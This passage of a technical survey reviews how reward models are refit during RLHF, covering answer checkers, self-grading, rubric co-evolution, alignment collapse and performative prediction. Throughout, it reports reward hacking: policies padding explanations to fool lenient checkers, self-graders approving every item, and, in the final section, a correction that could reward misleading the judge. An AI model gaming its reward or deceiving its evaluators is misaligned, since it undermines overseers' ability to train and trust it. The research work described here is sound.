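4. The reward model trains on the original and the invented comparisons, and a new policy trains on it from the original starting point.

The rule assumes that the answer a model gives most often is likely to be right. That is plausible for questions with one correct answer but less so for creative requests, which the threshold tends to exclude. For example, a request to explain why the sky is blue passed the threshold, while one for a five-word sentence about the writer's day did not.

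The invented labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time. That was still better than having the existing reward model rank two responses (56%) or asking the policy which was better (52%). Some of the errors may be systematic, because the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to favor longer responses regardless of whether people prefer them.

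With these labels, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% according to the simulated annotator. When people supplied the original labels and judged the results, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama had less success when they reimplemented the method, which reached 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds. It also did worse than PPO in both tests with Qwen, and better only with Pythia on chat. This is weak evidence against the original results, because they had no public code and trained the method on fewer responses than PPO in the summary experiments.

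*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that produce its responses. These can show how the policy has changed, but not what a judge would think of its new behaviour.

### Behaviour that no one has judged

In the worked example at the start, the reward model overrated behaviour C, which appeared in no labelled pair. Importance weighting would only change the weights on comparisons between A and B, so nothing in the data would correct C's score.

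A language model gives every response some probability, so in theory the importance weights are always defined, but a finite data set still misses most rare behaviour. If the starting policy produces some exploit once in ten million responses, the chance that it appears at least once among the 557,000 responses in the summary data is about 5%. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the coverage factor becomes too large in this case for the bound to be useful. Their factor also includes a term for changes in the prompts, but the importance weight does not, so it would not correct for users who start asking about new topics. Calculating the weight also requires the old probability of every labelled response, which developers may not have for text written by people or by another company's model.

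Lang and colleagues' method would put C into the training data, but with the wrong label. At a beta of 0.2, the policy did C three quarters of the time. At that rate, C is usually the largest group among ten responses, so the method would record it as preferred to A. If the judge actually compared the two once, it would almost certainly prefer A.

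## Updating the reward model at every training step with an answer checker

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can label a new response with very little computation by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the known one. A reward model can then train on new labels at every step of policy training, rather than only at the end of a round. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two small language models.

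Many developers use a checker like this to supply the reward directly. But it applies fixed rules, so it rejects correct answers in forms that the rules don't cover. Liu and colleagues add that checkers usually judge only the finished response, which gives the policy little information about where its reasoning went wrong. In Cooper, a reward model supplies the policy's reward, and the checker helps to train that reward model.

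### The two stages of a training step

Cooper's reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the response, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,700 responses from eleven language models, keeping only responses on which the checker and another language model agreed. Each step of joint training then has two stages, policy training (1 to 3) and the reward model update (4 to 6):

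1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem in the batch.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The policy trains on how each score compares with the others for the same problem.
4. The system picks, at random, one response that the checker accepts.
5. A language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and repeats the attempt until the checker rejects the result.
6. The reward model trains to score the original above the corrupted version. If the system cannot build a pair, it skips the problem.

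The policy stage uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces each score with an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four responses scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 give the same advantages, so a tiny scoring error can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. If all the scores are equal, the group contributes nothing.

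The reward model trains with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the checker in place of a human judge. The two responses in a pair share most of their wording, so the reward model has to tell them apart by what changed. The correct response comes from the current policy, which keeps the training data close to the policy's style. However, the wrong response is always an edited version of a correct one rather than a mistake the policy made itself. If the policy learned to get a high score with a page of text that contained no answer, no pair would directly train the reward model to score that text lower. The reward model would have to generalize from other pairs.

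### Why the checker can miss correct answers

Hong and colleagues tested the checker, a program called Math-Verify, on 1,098 responses.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong responses | 15 | 534 |

The checker's precision, the share of its acceptances that are right, is 345 out of 360, or 96%. Its recall, the share of correct responses that it accepts, is 345 out of 549, or 63%. Cooper needs one correct response per problem, so missing one does little harm as long as the checker accepts another. Accepting a wrong response does more harm, because training then raises the reward model's score for that response.

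The table also shows why Cooper creates wrong responses by corrupting ones the checker accepted. Of the 738 responses that the checker rejected, 204 were correct, so using rejections as the wrong half of each pair would mislabel 28% of them. These errors would fall on correct answers in unusual formats, and the reward model would learn to make the same mistake as the checker. A corrupted response starts from one whose format the checker could read, so if the rewrite left the answer correct, the checker would probably accept it again and the system would try once more.

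The checker's 96% precision was measured on a test set in which half the responses were correct. On harder problems, more responses are wrong, so wrong responses make up a larger share of those the checker accepts, and the resulting pairs are less reliable. If the checker still accepts 63% of correct responses and 2.7% of wrong ones, its precision falls to 85% when the policy is right 20% of the time, and to 55% when it is right 5% of the time.

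### The collapse under a frozen reward model

Hong and colleagues trained each policy in three ways: with the checker alone, with the frozen reward model, and with Cooper. Training consisted of ten passes over 10,000 problems, about 195 steps in total. Around step 120, the average reward from the frozen model jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on test problems fell. With Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5.

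The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and the average for the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checker alone | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.10 | 76.44 | 30.78 | 77.02 |
| SVAMP | 84.60 | 87.26 | 72.04 | 87.65 |
| MATH500 | 54.63 | 57.55 | 29.70 | 58.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.17 | 23.33 | 1.43 | 23.22 |
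| Math Odyssey | 39.33 | 42.83 | 11.89 | 44.17 |
| Qwen average, as printed | 54.93 | 57.48 | 38.91 | 58.02 |
| Qwen average, recalculated | 54.57 | 57.48 | 29.17 | 58.02 |
| Llama average | 38.50 | 42.19 | 24.80 | 42.69 |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the Qwen collapse. The five scores under the frozen reward model average 29.2, not the printed 38.91. In the text, accuracy on MATH500 drops from 58% to below 52%, but in the table it drops to 29.70%. The paper calls the fall in the average a 16% relative decrease, but 16 is the difference in percentage points between the printed averages. The individual scores give a fall of 25 points, nearly half of the starting accuracy. The Llama figures add up correctly and also show a collapse, so there is little doubt that the Qwen collapse happened.

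The frozen reward model had 89.4% accuracy on a fixed test, among the best for its size. Under Cooper, accuracy on that test stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so the updates prevented the collapse while barely changing the test score. Presumably they changed how the reward model scored the policy's new responses, which the test did not contain.

### How much Cooper adds to the checker

Cooper's advantage over the frozen reward model is very large, but its advantage over the checker alone is 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. Cooper did slightly worse than the checker on OlympiadBench with Qwen and on Math Odyssey with Llama. Hong and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem to make the scores more stable, but they don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. When they rounded Cooper's rewards to 0 or 1, the values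 the checker gives, the average score was 57.86.

A checker that misses 37% of correct answers trains a policy almost as well as Cooper does. One likely reason is that the policy learns to write answers in a format the checker can read, so the checker misses fewer of them. For problems like these, using the checker directly is also simpler and avoids training a second model. Another simple option is to use the frozen reward model and stop training early. The paper reports that the policy trained this way reached about 58% on MATH500 before it collapsed, roughly where Cooper finished.

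The experiment gives good evidence that reliable labels on the policy's current behaviour can keep a reward model usable, but much weaker evidence that a developer with a good checker needs a reward model at all.

### Checkers that accept too much

Outside mathematics and code, a checker may be wrong in ways that a policy can exploit. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), using rules that allow or block a computer action. Their policy had to explain each decision, and a program could work out exactly which features of the situation had caused the decision.

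They then trained the policy on deliberately flawed checkers. One gave full credit to any explanation that cited enough features to settle the decision, even if it also cited irrelevant ones. The policy began to cite about eight features when three were enough. By the end, this checker's reward was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. Another checker checked only whether the decision was right. Nearly every response passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

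In these experiments, accepting too much did about 2.3 times as much damage as rejecting too much for the same rate of ranking errors, though the size of that ratio was uncertain in repeat runs. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a contrary result on school mathematics, where random false rejections hurt more than random false acceptances. The two findings are compatible if the damage depends on whether the policy can reliably trigger the error, which it can do by adding irrelevant features but not when errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) similarly found that systematic checker errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate did not predict which.

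### Training one model to solve and to grade

Several projects in 2026 went further than Cooper and trained a single model both to answer and to grade. In *V_1* (2026), a model writes programs and then scores them in pairs, and test cases determine the correct verdicts. For each program it grades, the model receives a reward of 1 minus the distance between the score it gave and the correct verdict, but only if that distance is at most 0.2.

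Without this limit, the model learned to score everything near 0.5. If it cannot tell whether a program works and the odds are even, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 all get an average reward of 0.5, but only a score of 0.5 avoids the risk of getting no reward. With the limit, a score of 0.5 always gets no reward, while 0 or 1 still gets 0.5 on average. The model also started to write empty programs, because they were easy to grade correctly. Training the grading only on pairs with at least one working program fixed this. Joint training then produced better programs than training on writing alone with the same number of samples.

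Here the tests protected both the reward for writing and the reward for grading. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the policy's reward comes from its own grades. They used instructions that a program can check, such as word limits and required keywords, but kept that program out of most training runs and used it to measure the results on the IFEval benchmark. A language model graded each response against a checklist.

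| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy grades itself | 400 | 55.1 |
| The policy grades itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| Frozen grader, 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2 |
| Frozen grader, 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0 |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9 |

A policy that grades itself can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Both change the same weights, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. The policy drifted towards answering "yes" to every item on the checklist. A frozen copy of the same model graded too poorly to help, but it did no harm over 200 steps, which suggests that the shared updates caused the collapse.

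The safeguards were correct labels from outside, graded examples of the policy's recent responses, repeated votes on each item, and a penalty for approving items in responses that had failed overall. Even with these safeguards, the gain from self-grading was small compared with the gain from a larger frozen grader, although the self-grading runs were also shorter. Cooper avoids this failure because it trains its reward model only to rank pairs that the checker has confirmed, and does not reward it for lenient grading.

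Policies can also hack larger frozen graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong grader on medical and scientific questions. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end of training. But a panel of graders rejected some of the new credit that the strong grader gave.

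Other methods have no correct labels and, like that of Lang and colleagues, treat the policy's most common answer as correct. *Co-RL* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way collapsed late in training as it reinforced its own wrong majority answers. Two different models that supplied each other's labels remained stable and finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which also uses no correct labels, freezing the grader lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen grader's error rate rose as the policy changed. So a grader can benefit from updates even without a checker, as long as its labels do not simply repeat the policy's answers.

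### Proofs, which have no answer to look up

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader and a proof writer in alternating rounds. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, and the grader learned to match their scores and list the flaws it found.

This meant the grader could earn full reward by giving the right mark and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its score part of the grader's reward. The second model's average score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were no less accurate.

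In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians:

1. The grader analyses each new proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several reviews check whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no flaw survives review, it gets full marks. The system discards uncertain cases or sends them to experts.

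Running a weak grader several times on the same proof gives better labels than running it once. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight independent analyses will find it. But if the grader cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw gets full marks however many analyses are run, and the next grader is trained on that label. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in spot checks.

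The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the scores do not come from the grader used in training. The results relied on a very large search, with 64 candidate proofs and 64 analyses of each, refined up to 16 times. The model was not compared with a policy trained on a frozen grader, so it is unknown how much the repeated updates contributed.

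### Writing, role-play and general questions

For open-ended tasks, several systems update a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria for a particular question, and leave the model that applies it fixed. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) alternated between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 of training the rubric writer. The rubric writer earned a reward when its criteria helped a small judge prefer the better of two responses. No person chose which response was better. One method assumed that the policy had improved and labelled the newer response as better, which would be wrong if the policy had started to exploit its reward.

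The resulting policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.3% when the rubric writer was trained first and then frozen. Much of that difference may come from the choice of comparisons, since pairing new responses with old ones requires a changing policy. When both schemes used the same kinds of comparison, joint training scored only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher. A policy trained with a conventional frozen reward model averaged only 59.7%, even though that reward model was much more accurate on standard tests.

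More frequent switching did not help. The policy averaged 67.9% when training switched between the policy and the reward model every 2 steps, 69.3% when it switched every 50 and 68.7% when it switched every 100. But some designs need frequent updates. *CoRe* (2026), on video generation, refits its reward model five to ten times per generator step. This kept the average scores of generated and real clips close, whereas the gap kept growing with a fixed reward model. The paper acknowledges that equal scores do not guarantee equal quality.

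A fixed timetable can also stop providing a useful training signal. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reran the alternating scheme and found that average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% at step 500 to 61.0% at step 1,000. By then, for 44% of prompts, every response received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts. The paper's method retrains the rubric writer when many rewards become both high and equal, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. It beat the best fixed timetable on all eight tasks tested.

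*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revised the whole scoring system for writing and role-play, including the rules for combining and penalising scores. Every five steps, a language model examined recent responses, proposed changes and tested them on those same responses, keeping the old system if no change helped. Quality, as scored by three other language models, rose by 2.1 points for writing and 4.8 for role-play over the untrained policy. The share of writing outputs with known signs of reward hacking rose from 7.7% to about 14% with fixed rubrics, but fell to 6.5% with the revised system.

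They also froze the final scoring system and used it to train a new policy from the start. The new policy scored 60.6 on role-play, compared with 65.7 for the policy that had trained while the scoring system changed, and slightly below the untrained policy's 60.9. As in the Atari games, a scoring system that had worked well for one policy failed when it was frozen and used to train another.

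## When the policy's own outputs distort the reward model's next fit

In most cases so far, correct labels on the policy's current behaviour improved the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe conditions in which repeated refits make the policy worse even though every label is correct. The policy's outputs become the reward model's training data, so changing the policy also changes the next reward model, an effect that ordinary training ignores. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

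### The two parts of the gradient

They treat training as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing responses, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on them. Let θ stand for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's mean learned reward minus its KL penalty, L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses, and φ\*(θ) is the set of weights that minimises this loss. A policy trained with the refit in view would maximise

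F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ))

Because θ appears twice, the chain rule gives a gradient with two parts:

gradient of F = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ\*/dθ

The ordinary policy gradient, ∂J/∂θ, treats the reward model as fixed. The product after it, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the policy's learned reward by the effect of the policy on those weights. REINFORCE and PPO omit this term, however often engineers refit the reward model.

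To find dφ\*/dθ, note that the slope of the loss, ∂L/∂φ, is zero at the best fit. When the policy changes slightly, the reward model's weights have to move so that the slope returns to zero:

H × dφ\*/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to φ. Solving gives dφ\*/dθ = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ. This step assumes the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Strong convexity ensures that there is a single best fit and that H has an inverse.

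### An example with one number

Suppose the policy's action is a single number y, and the true reward is U(y) = 10 × exp(−0.2 × (y − 3)²), which peaks at y = 3. The reward model can represent only a straight line through zero, w × y. The policy maximises w × y − 0.1y², where the second term stands in for the KL penalty, so its best action is y = 5w. Each refit moves w a small step towards U(y)/y, the value at which the reward model predicts the current action's true reward.

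This process settles at y = 4.91, where the true reward is 4.82, less than half the maximum. The reward model also scores this action at 4.82, so a refit has no error to correct. But the reward model's slope is wrong, because the learned reward rises by 0.98 per unit of y, just enough to balance the penalty, while the true reward falls by 3.68.

The steering term corrects the slope. For this reward model it equals

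y × (U′(y)/y − U(y)/y²) = U′(y) − w

where U′ is the slope of the true reward. The ordinary gradient is w − 0.2y. In the sum, w cancels and leaves U′(y) − 0.2y, which is the gradient of the true reward minus the penalty. A policy that follows the full gradient settles at y = 2.86, with a true reward of 9.96.

### Influence functions and the correction

Gauthier and colleagues extend this to neural networks with influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how a model's fitted weights would change if one training example counted slightly more:

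influence of a response = −H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on that response

For example, if a reward model gives every response the same score, the score that minimizes squared error is the average label. If that average is 5, giving an extra weight of 0.01 to a response labelled 9 raises the score by about 0.04, so the response's influence is 4.

They prove that dφ\*/dθ is the average, over the policy's responses, of each response's influence times the gradient of its log-probability. An ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the reward in place of the influence. The full gradient is therefore what ordinary training would produce with this effective reward:

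effective reward = learned reward + G · influence

G is the average gradient of the learned reward with respect to φ. The added term is positive when training on a response would raise the policy's learned reward overall.

Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues take three shortcuts. They treat H as the identity matrix, replace G with the response's own gradient, and use the reward model's current weights instead of fully refitted ones. The result estimates how training on a response would change that response's own score. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is (r − U) times the gradient of r, where r is the learned reward and U the true reward. The corrected score is therefore

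r − g × (r − U) × n

where n is the squared norm of the gradient of r and g sets the strength of the correction. A response with r = 8, U = 5 and n = 2 gets 8 − 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 7.4 when g is 0.1. It now ranks below a response that the reward model accurately scores at 7.6, which needs no correction. An underrated response gains instead.

The formula is equivalent to (1 − gn) × r + gn × U, or 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 in the example. The correction therefore adds the true reward directly to the training signal, which is an advantage over ordinary training. For comparisons, r becomes the reward model's predicted chance that a response beats a reference response, and U becomes the judge's preference.

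### The simulations

In the main simulation, an action consists of ten numbers. The true reward peaks at 10, when the first two numbers are 2.5 and the rest are 0. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and then supplies five new actions, and the reward model trains on the latest 50 actions and their true rewards.

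With ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, but it converged close to the peak when the correction was applied. Gauthier and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found the result robust.

The corrected policy, however, had access to the true reward of every action it tried. A simpler simulation, with a linear reward model and 50-dimensional actions, shows how much this can matter. In it, g is 0.1 and n is the squared length of the action. At the peak, n is 12, so the corrected score is 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned reward. Near the peak, then, the policy was training mainly on the true reward, and a designer with access to the true reward would not need a reward model.

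Two further tests suggest simpler remedies. Ordinary training largely avoided the collapse when the reward model's hidden layers had 256 units instead of 32. The policy also approached the peak with the small reward model when that model kept training on all past samples, which is consistent with the benefit of keeping data from earlier rounds. Enlarging the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help, perhaps because 500 samples still cover only the latest 100 iterations.

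The 50-item buffer covers only ten iterations, and the random variation in the policy's actions shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so late in the run the buffer holds almost identical actions. These data determine the level of the learned reward near the current action but provide little information about its slope. This probably contributes to the drift, as in the one-number example.

The assumption of strong convexity also failed. Gauthier and colleagues computed H at 81 points during training, and its smallest eigenvalue was negative every time, reaching −10.2. The loss therefore curved downwards in at least one direction at each point, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to this reward model. The gradient of the correction computed with H⁻¹ and the gradient from the shortcut had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports the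 shortcut as an approximation to the formula.

### The test with a language model

The policy in the language experiment was Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 500 prompts, it wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score. The reward model was a DeBERTa network in which only the final layer was trained. Fitting a final layer to comparisons is a form of logistic regression, so the convexity assumption is more reasonable here than in the simulation. A frozen Llama-3.2-1B served as the simulated judge.

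Gauthier and colleagues compared ordinary training with two corrections. The judge-based correction consults the simulated judge about every candidate response. The lookahead correction estimates the reward model's error from its latest update. If the update reduced a response's predicted advantage over the reference response, the earlier prediction was probably too high. The estimated error had the correct sign 92.7% of the time.

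Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-based correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
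| Judge-based against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A developer could use the lookahead correction without consulting a judge on every candidate. Its lead is small, and a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The judge-based correction's lead is too large to be a chance result of which questions were asked, but each method had only one training run. In the May 2026 version of the paper, which used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the answers, the judge-based correction won only 56.6%, and a cruder penalty that lowered the score of any response with a large gradient won 50.9%.

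The simulated judge scored a response by the probability the frozen model assigned to its words, so the "true reward" did not measure truthfulness. The policy also started from the frozen model, so the judge-based correction favours responses that the starting policy would be likely to give, much as a KL penalty does. None of the runs had an explicit KL penalty, and a run with one would help to establish whether the steering argument adds anything beyond the effect of such a penalty.

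Some of the gain may also come from more cautious answers. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the ordinary policy correctly answered that none do, while the policy with the judge-based correction declined to give information. Qwen's instructions were to punish confident falsehoods, which may favour refusals. The corrections did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a general knowledge test, which was about 49% for all three policies.

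### Why refitting worked in Atari

The Atari reward model kept all its earlier labels, which covered ordinary play as well as exploits. The small network in the ten-dimensional simulation had only a short window of nearly identical actions, so even correct labels gave it no information about other directions.

The effect is clearest in the linear case. Gauthier and colleagues consider an idealised version in which the policy always takes its best action, which is proportional to the reward model's weights. They prove that each refit adds a multiple of that action to the weights, so it can change their length but not their direction. The weights start with random errors in the 47 dimensions that don't affect the true reward. The typical combined size of these errors is 0.69, against 1.73 for the three useful dimensions, and refitting doesn't change this ratio.

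The paper also describes a second way training can fail, in which the policy may have moved to another overrated region by the time a refit corrects the first. The temporary drops in Atari scores fit this description. The paper's conclusion that omitting the steering term "inevitably" leads to collapse is too strong, since those scores recovered and ordinary training largely avoided collapse in the paper's own tests with a larger reward model and a full history.

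### Other ways to divide the game

STA-RLHF (2024) is one of several earlier methods that also split training into two levels. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places it among the leader–follower methods. Its policy also moves first and its reward model second. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it alternates between the two levels without deriving the steering term.

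PARL, another method from 2024, reverses the order. The reward model leads, and its training accounts for how the policy will respond. This order suits a designer who wants a reward that remains safe under optimisation, because the policy receives no credit for influencing the reward model.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses policies as both leader and follower, with no reward model at this stage of the game. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees that answer before giving its own. The method shares the Stackelberg name, but it does not address how a policy's outputs distort a reward model's later fit.

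### Predictors that change their own data

The same loop occurs outside language models. A platform that predicts which videos people will watch shows those videos more often, and this changes the viewing data for its next predictor. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. It defines stable predictors, which retraining leaves unchanged, and optimal predictors, which have the lowest loss when each predictor is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

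The convergence theorem mentioned with the four-round experiments depends on a single ratio:

sensitivity of the data to the predictor × smoothness of the loss / curvature of the loss

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most this ratio, so the process converges when the ratio is below 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this guarantee no longer holds if any assumption fails. In the one-number example, small refits settled at y = 4.91. But if each refit is complete and the policy then moves all the way to its best action, a small deviation from that point grows almost fivefold per round, so the process does not settle there.

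Convergence also does not guarantee a good result. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable and optimal predictors lie close together under certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable predictor has the highest loss of any predictor, and in some of these problems retraining is sure to converge. A reward model that has stopped changing may therefore still be wrong.

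Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result. Suppose the label on an item reflects its real quality q plus b times the score that the current predictor gives it. Retraining with a penalty of strength d on large scores gives

new score = (q + b × old score) / (1 + d)

This converges whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + d, so a large enough d gives convergence however strong the feedback is. With b = 1.5 and d = 1, scores settle at 2q, which doubles the scale but keeps the items in the right order. The order can change if the feedback differs between items. Suppose a frank answer has quality 1 and b = 0.2, and a flattering one has quality 0.7 and b = 1 because users come to expect flattery. With d = 1, their scores settle at 0.56 and 0.70, so the flattering answer ranks higher despite its lower quality.

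Hardt's analysis also helps explain the simulations. As in the answer-length example, a change in the mix of responses matters only if the reward model is too simple to match the judge. With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model would need only one refit, provided that the labels don't depend on the learned reward (b = 0) and every response keeps some chance of appearing. The collapse in the ten-dimensional simulation therefore depends on the reward model having too little capacity or too little data. The tests with a larger network and a full history also suggest this.

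With limited data, errors also carry over from one round to the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the error of a refit into new sampling error and error inherited through data that the previous predictor produced. If each refit passes on 80% of the previous error and adds new, independent error of constant size, the error's standard deviation eventually reaches 1.67 times that of a single refit. An error estimate based only on the latest batch would miss the inherited part.

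The loop remains even without a reward model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train a policy directly on preferences between its own responses. It proves that such training can oscillate when preferences form a cycle, and can collapse onto a few responses when preferences have a consistent order. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, the KL penalty has a strength of 0.2, and the policy starts out equally likely to produce either response. Under one such method, if the reference policy is updated to the latest policy every round, each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.65, and A's probability reaches 99.3% after ten rounds. With a fixed reference policy, it stays at 62%.

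### Whether the correction could reward manipulation

The steering term credits a policy for its influence on the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues' exact objective is the learned reward after the refit, which can differ from the true reward, although they present the term as self-correcting. They note that a response gets a bonus if training on it makes the reward model overestimate that response.

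In one special case, a policy cannot gain by distorting the reward model. This is when the reward model is trained with squared error on only the policy's current responses, has an adjustable constant term, and has no penalty on large weights. Its average score then equals the average label, so maximising F means maximising the average label minus the KL penalty. This no longer holds when the reward model is trained on comparisons, because they determine only the differences between scores, while F depends on the scores themselves.

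Even in the special case, the policy gains from anything that raises the labels, including misleading the judge. Suppose a response is worth 5 and the reward model scores it at 5, but it would fool a judge into giving it 8. With g = 0.1 and n = 2, the correction uses the judge's 8 as the true reward and raises the score to 5.6. The correction therefore rewards the deception immediately, while ordinary training would reward it only after the reward model had learned from the mistaken label.

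*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while trying to maximise it. It calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it learns. In one grid world, an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It learns which career is right by asking a parent. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask, so it stayed undecided and took the money. This was worth 4.9 by its own uncertain reward but −0.1 by the correct one.

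Their remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then went directly to the stethoscope. In RLHF, this would mean fitting the reward model only to responses from a fixed policy. The policy being trained would no longer influence the fit, but the reward model would also lose the labels on new behaviour that repaired exploits in Atari. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

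Leaving out the steering term may therefore offer some protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a task in which a predictor of two numbers could reduce its later error on one by deliberately mispredicting the other. Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training, which repeatedly copies the most successful of several learners, often did. A developer who runs several policies through repeated refits and keeps the one with the highest learned reward could create the same incentive without adding a steering term. Rotating learners between environments removed the effect in the paper's simple tests but did not work well in its simulation of content recommendation.

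*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to interfere with its reward process. The exact steering term instead makes influence on the reward model part of what the policy maximises. Whether that leads to manipulation depends on how easily the policy can mislead its judge. Gauthier and colleagues used exact true rewards in their simulations and a fixed formula as the judge in their language experiment, so neither tested the correction with a person the policy could deceive.
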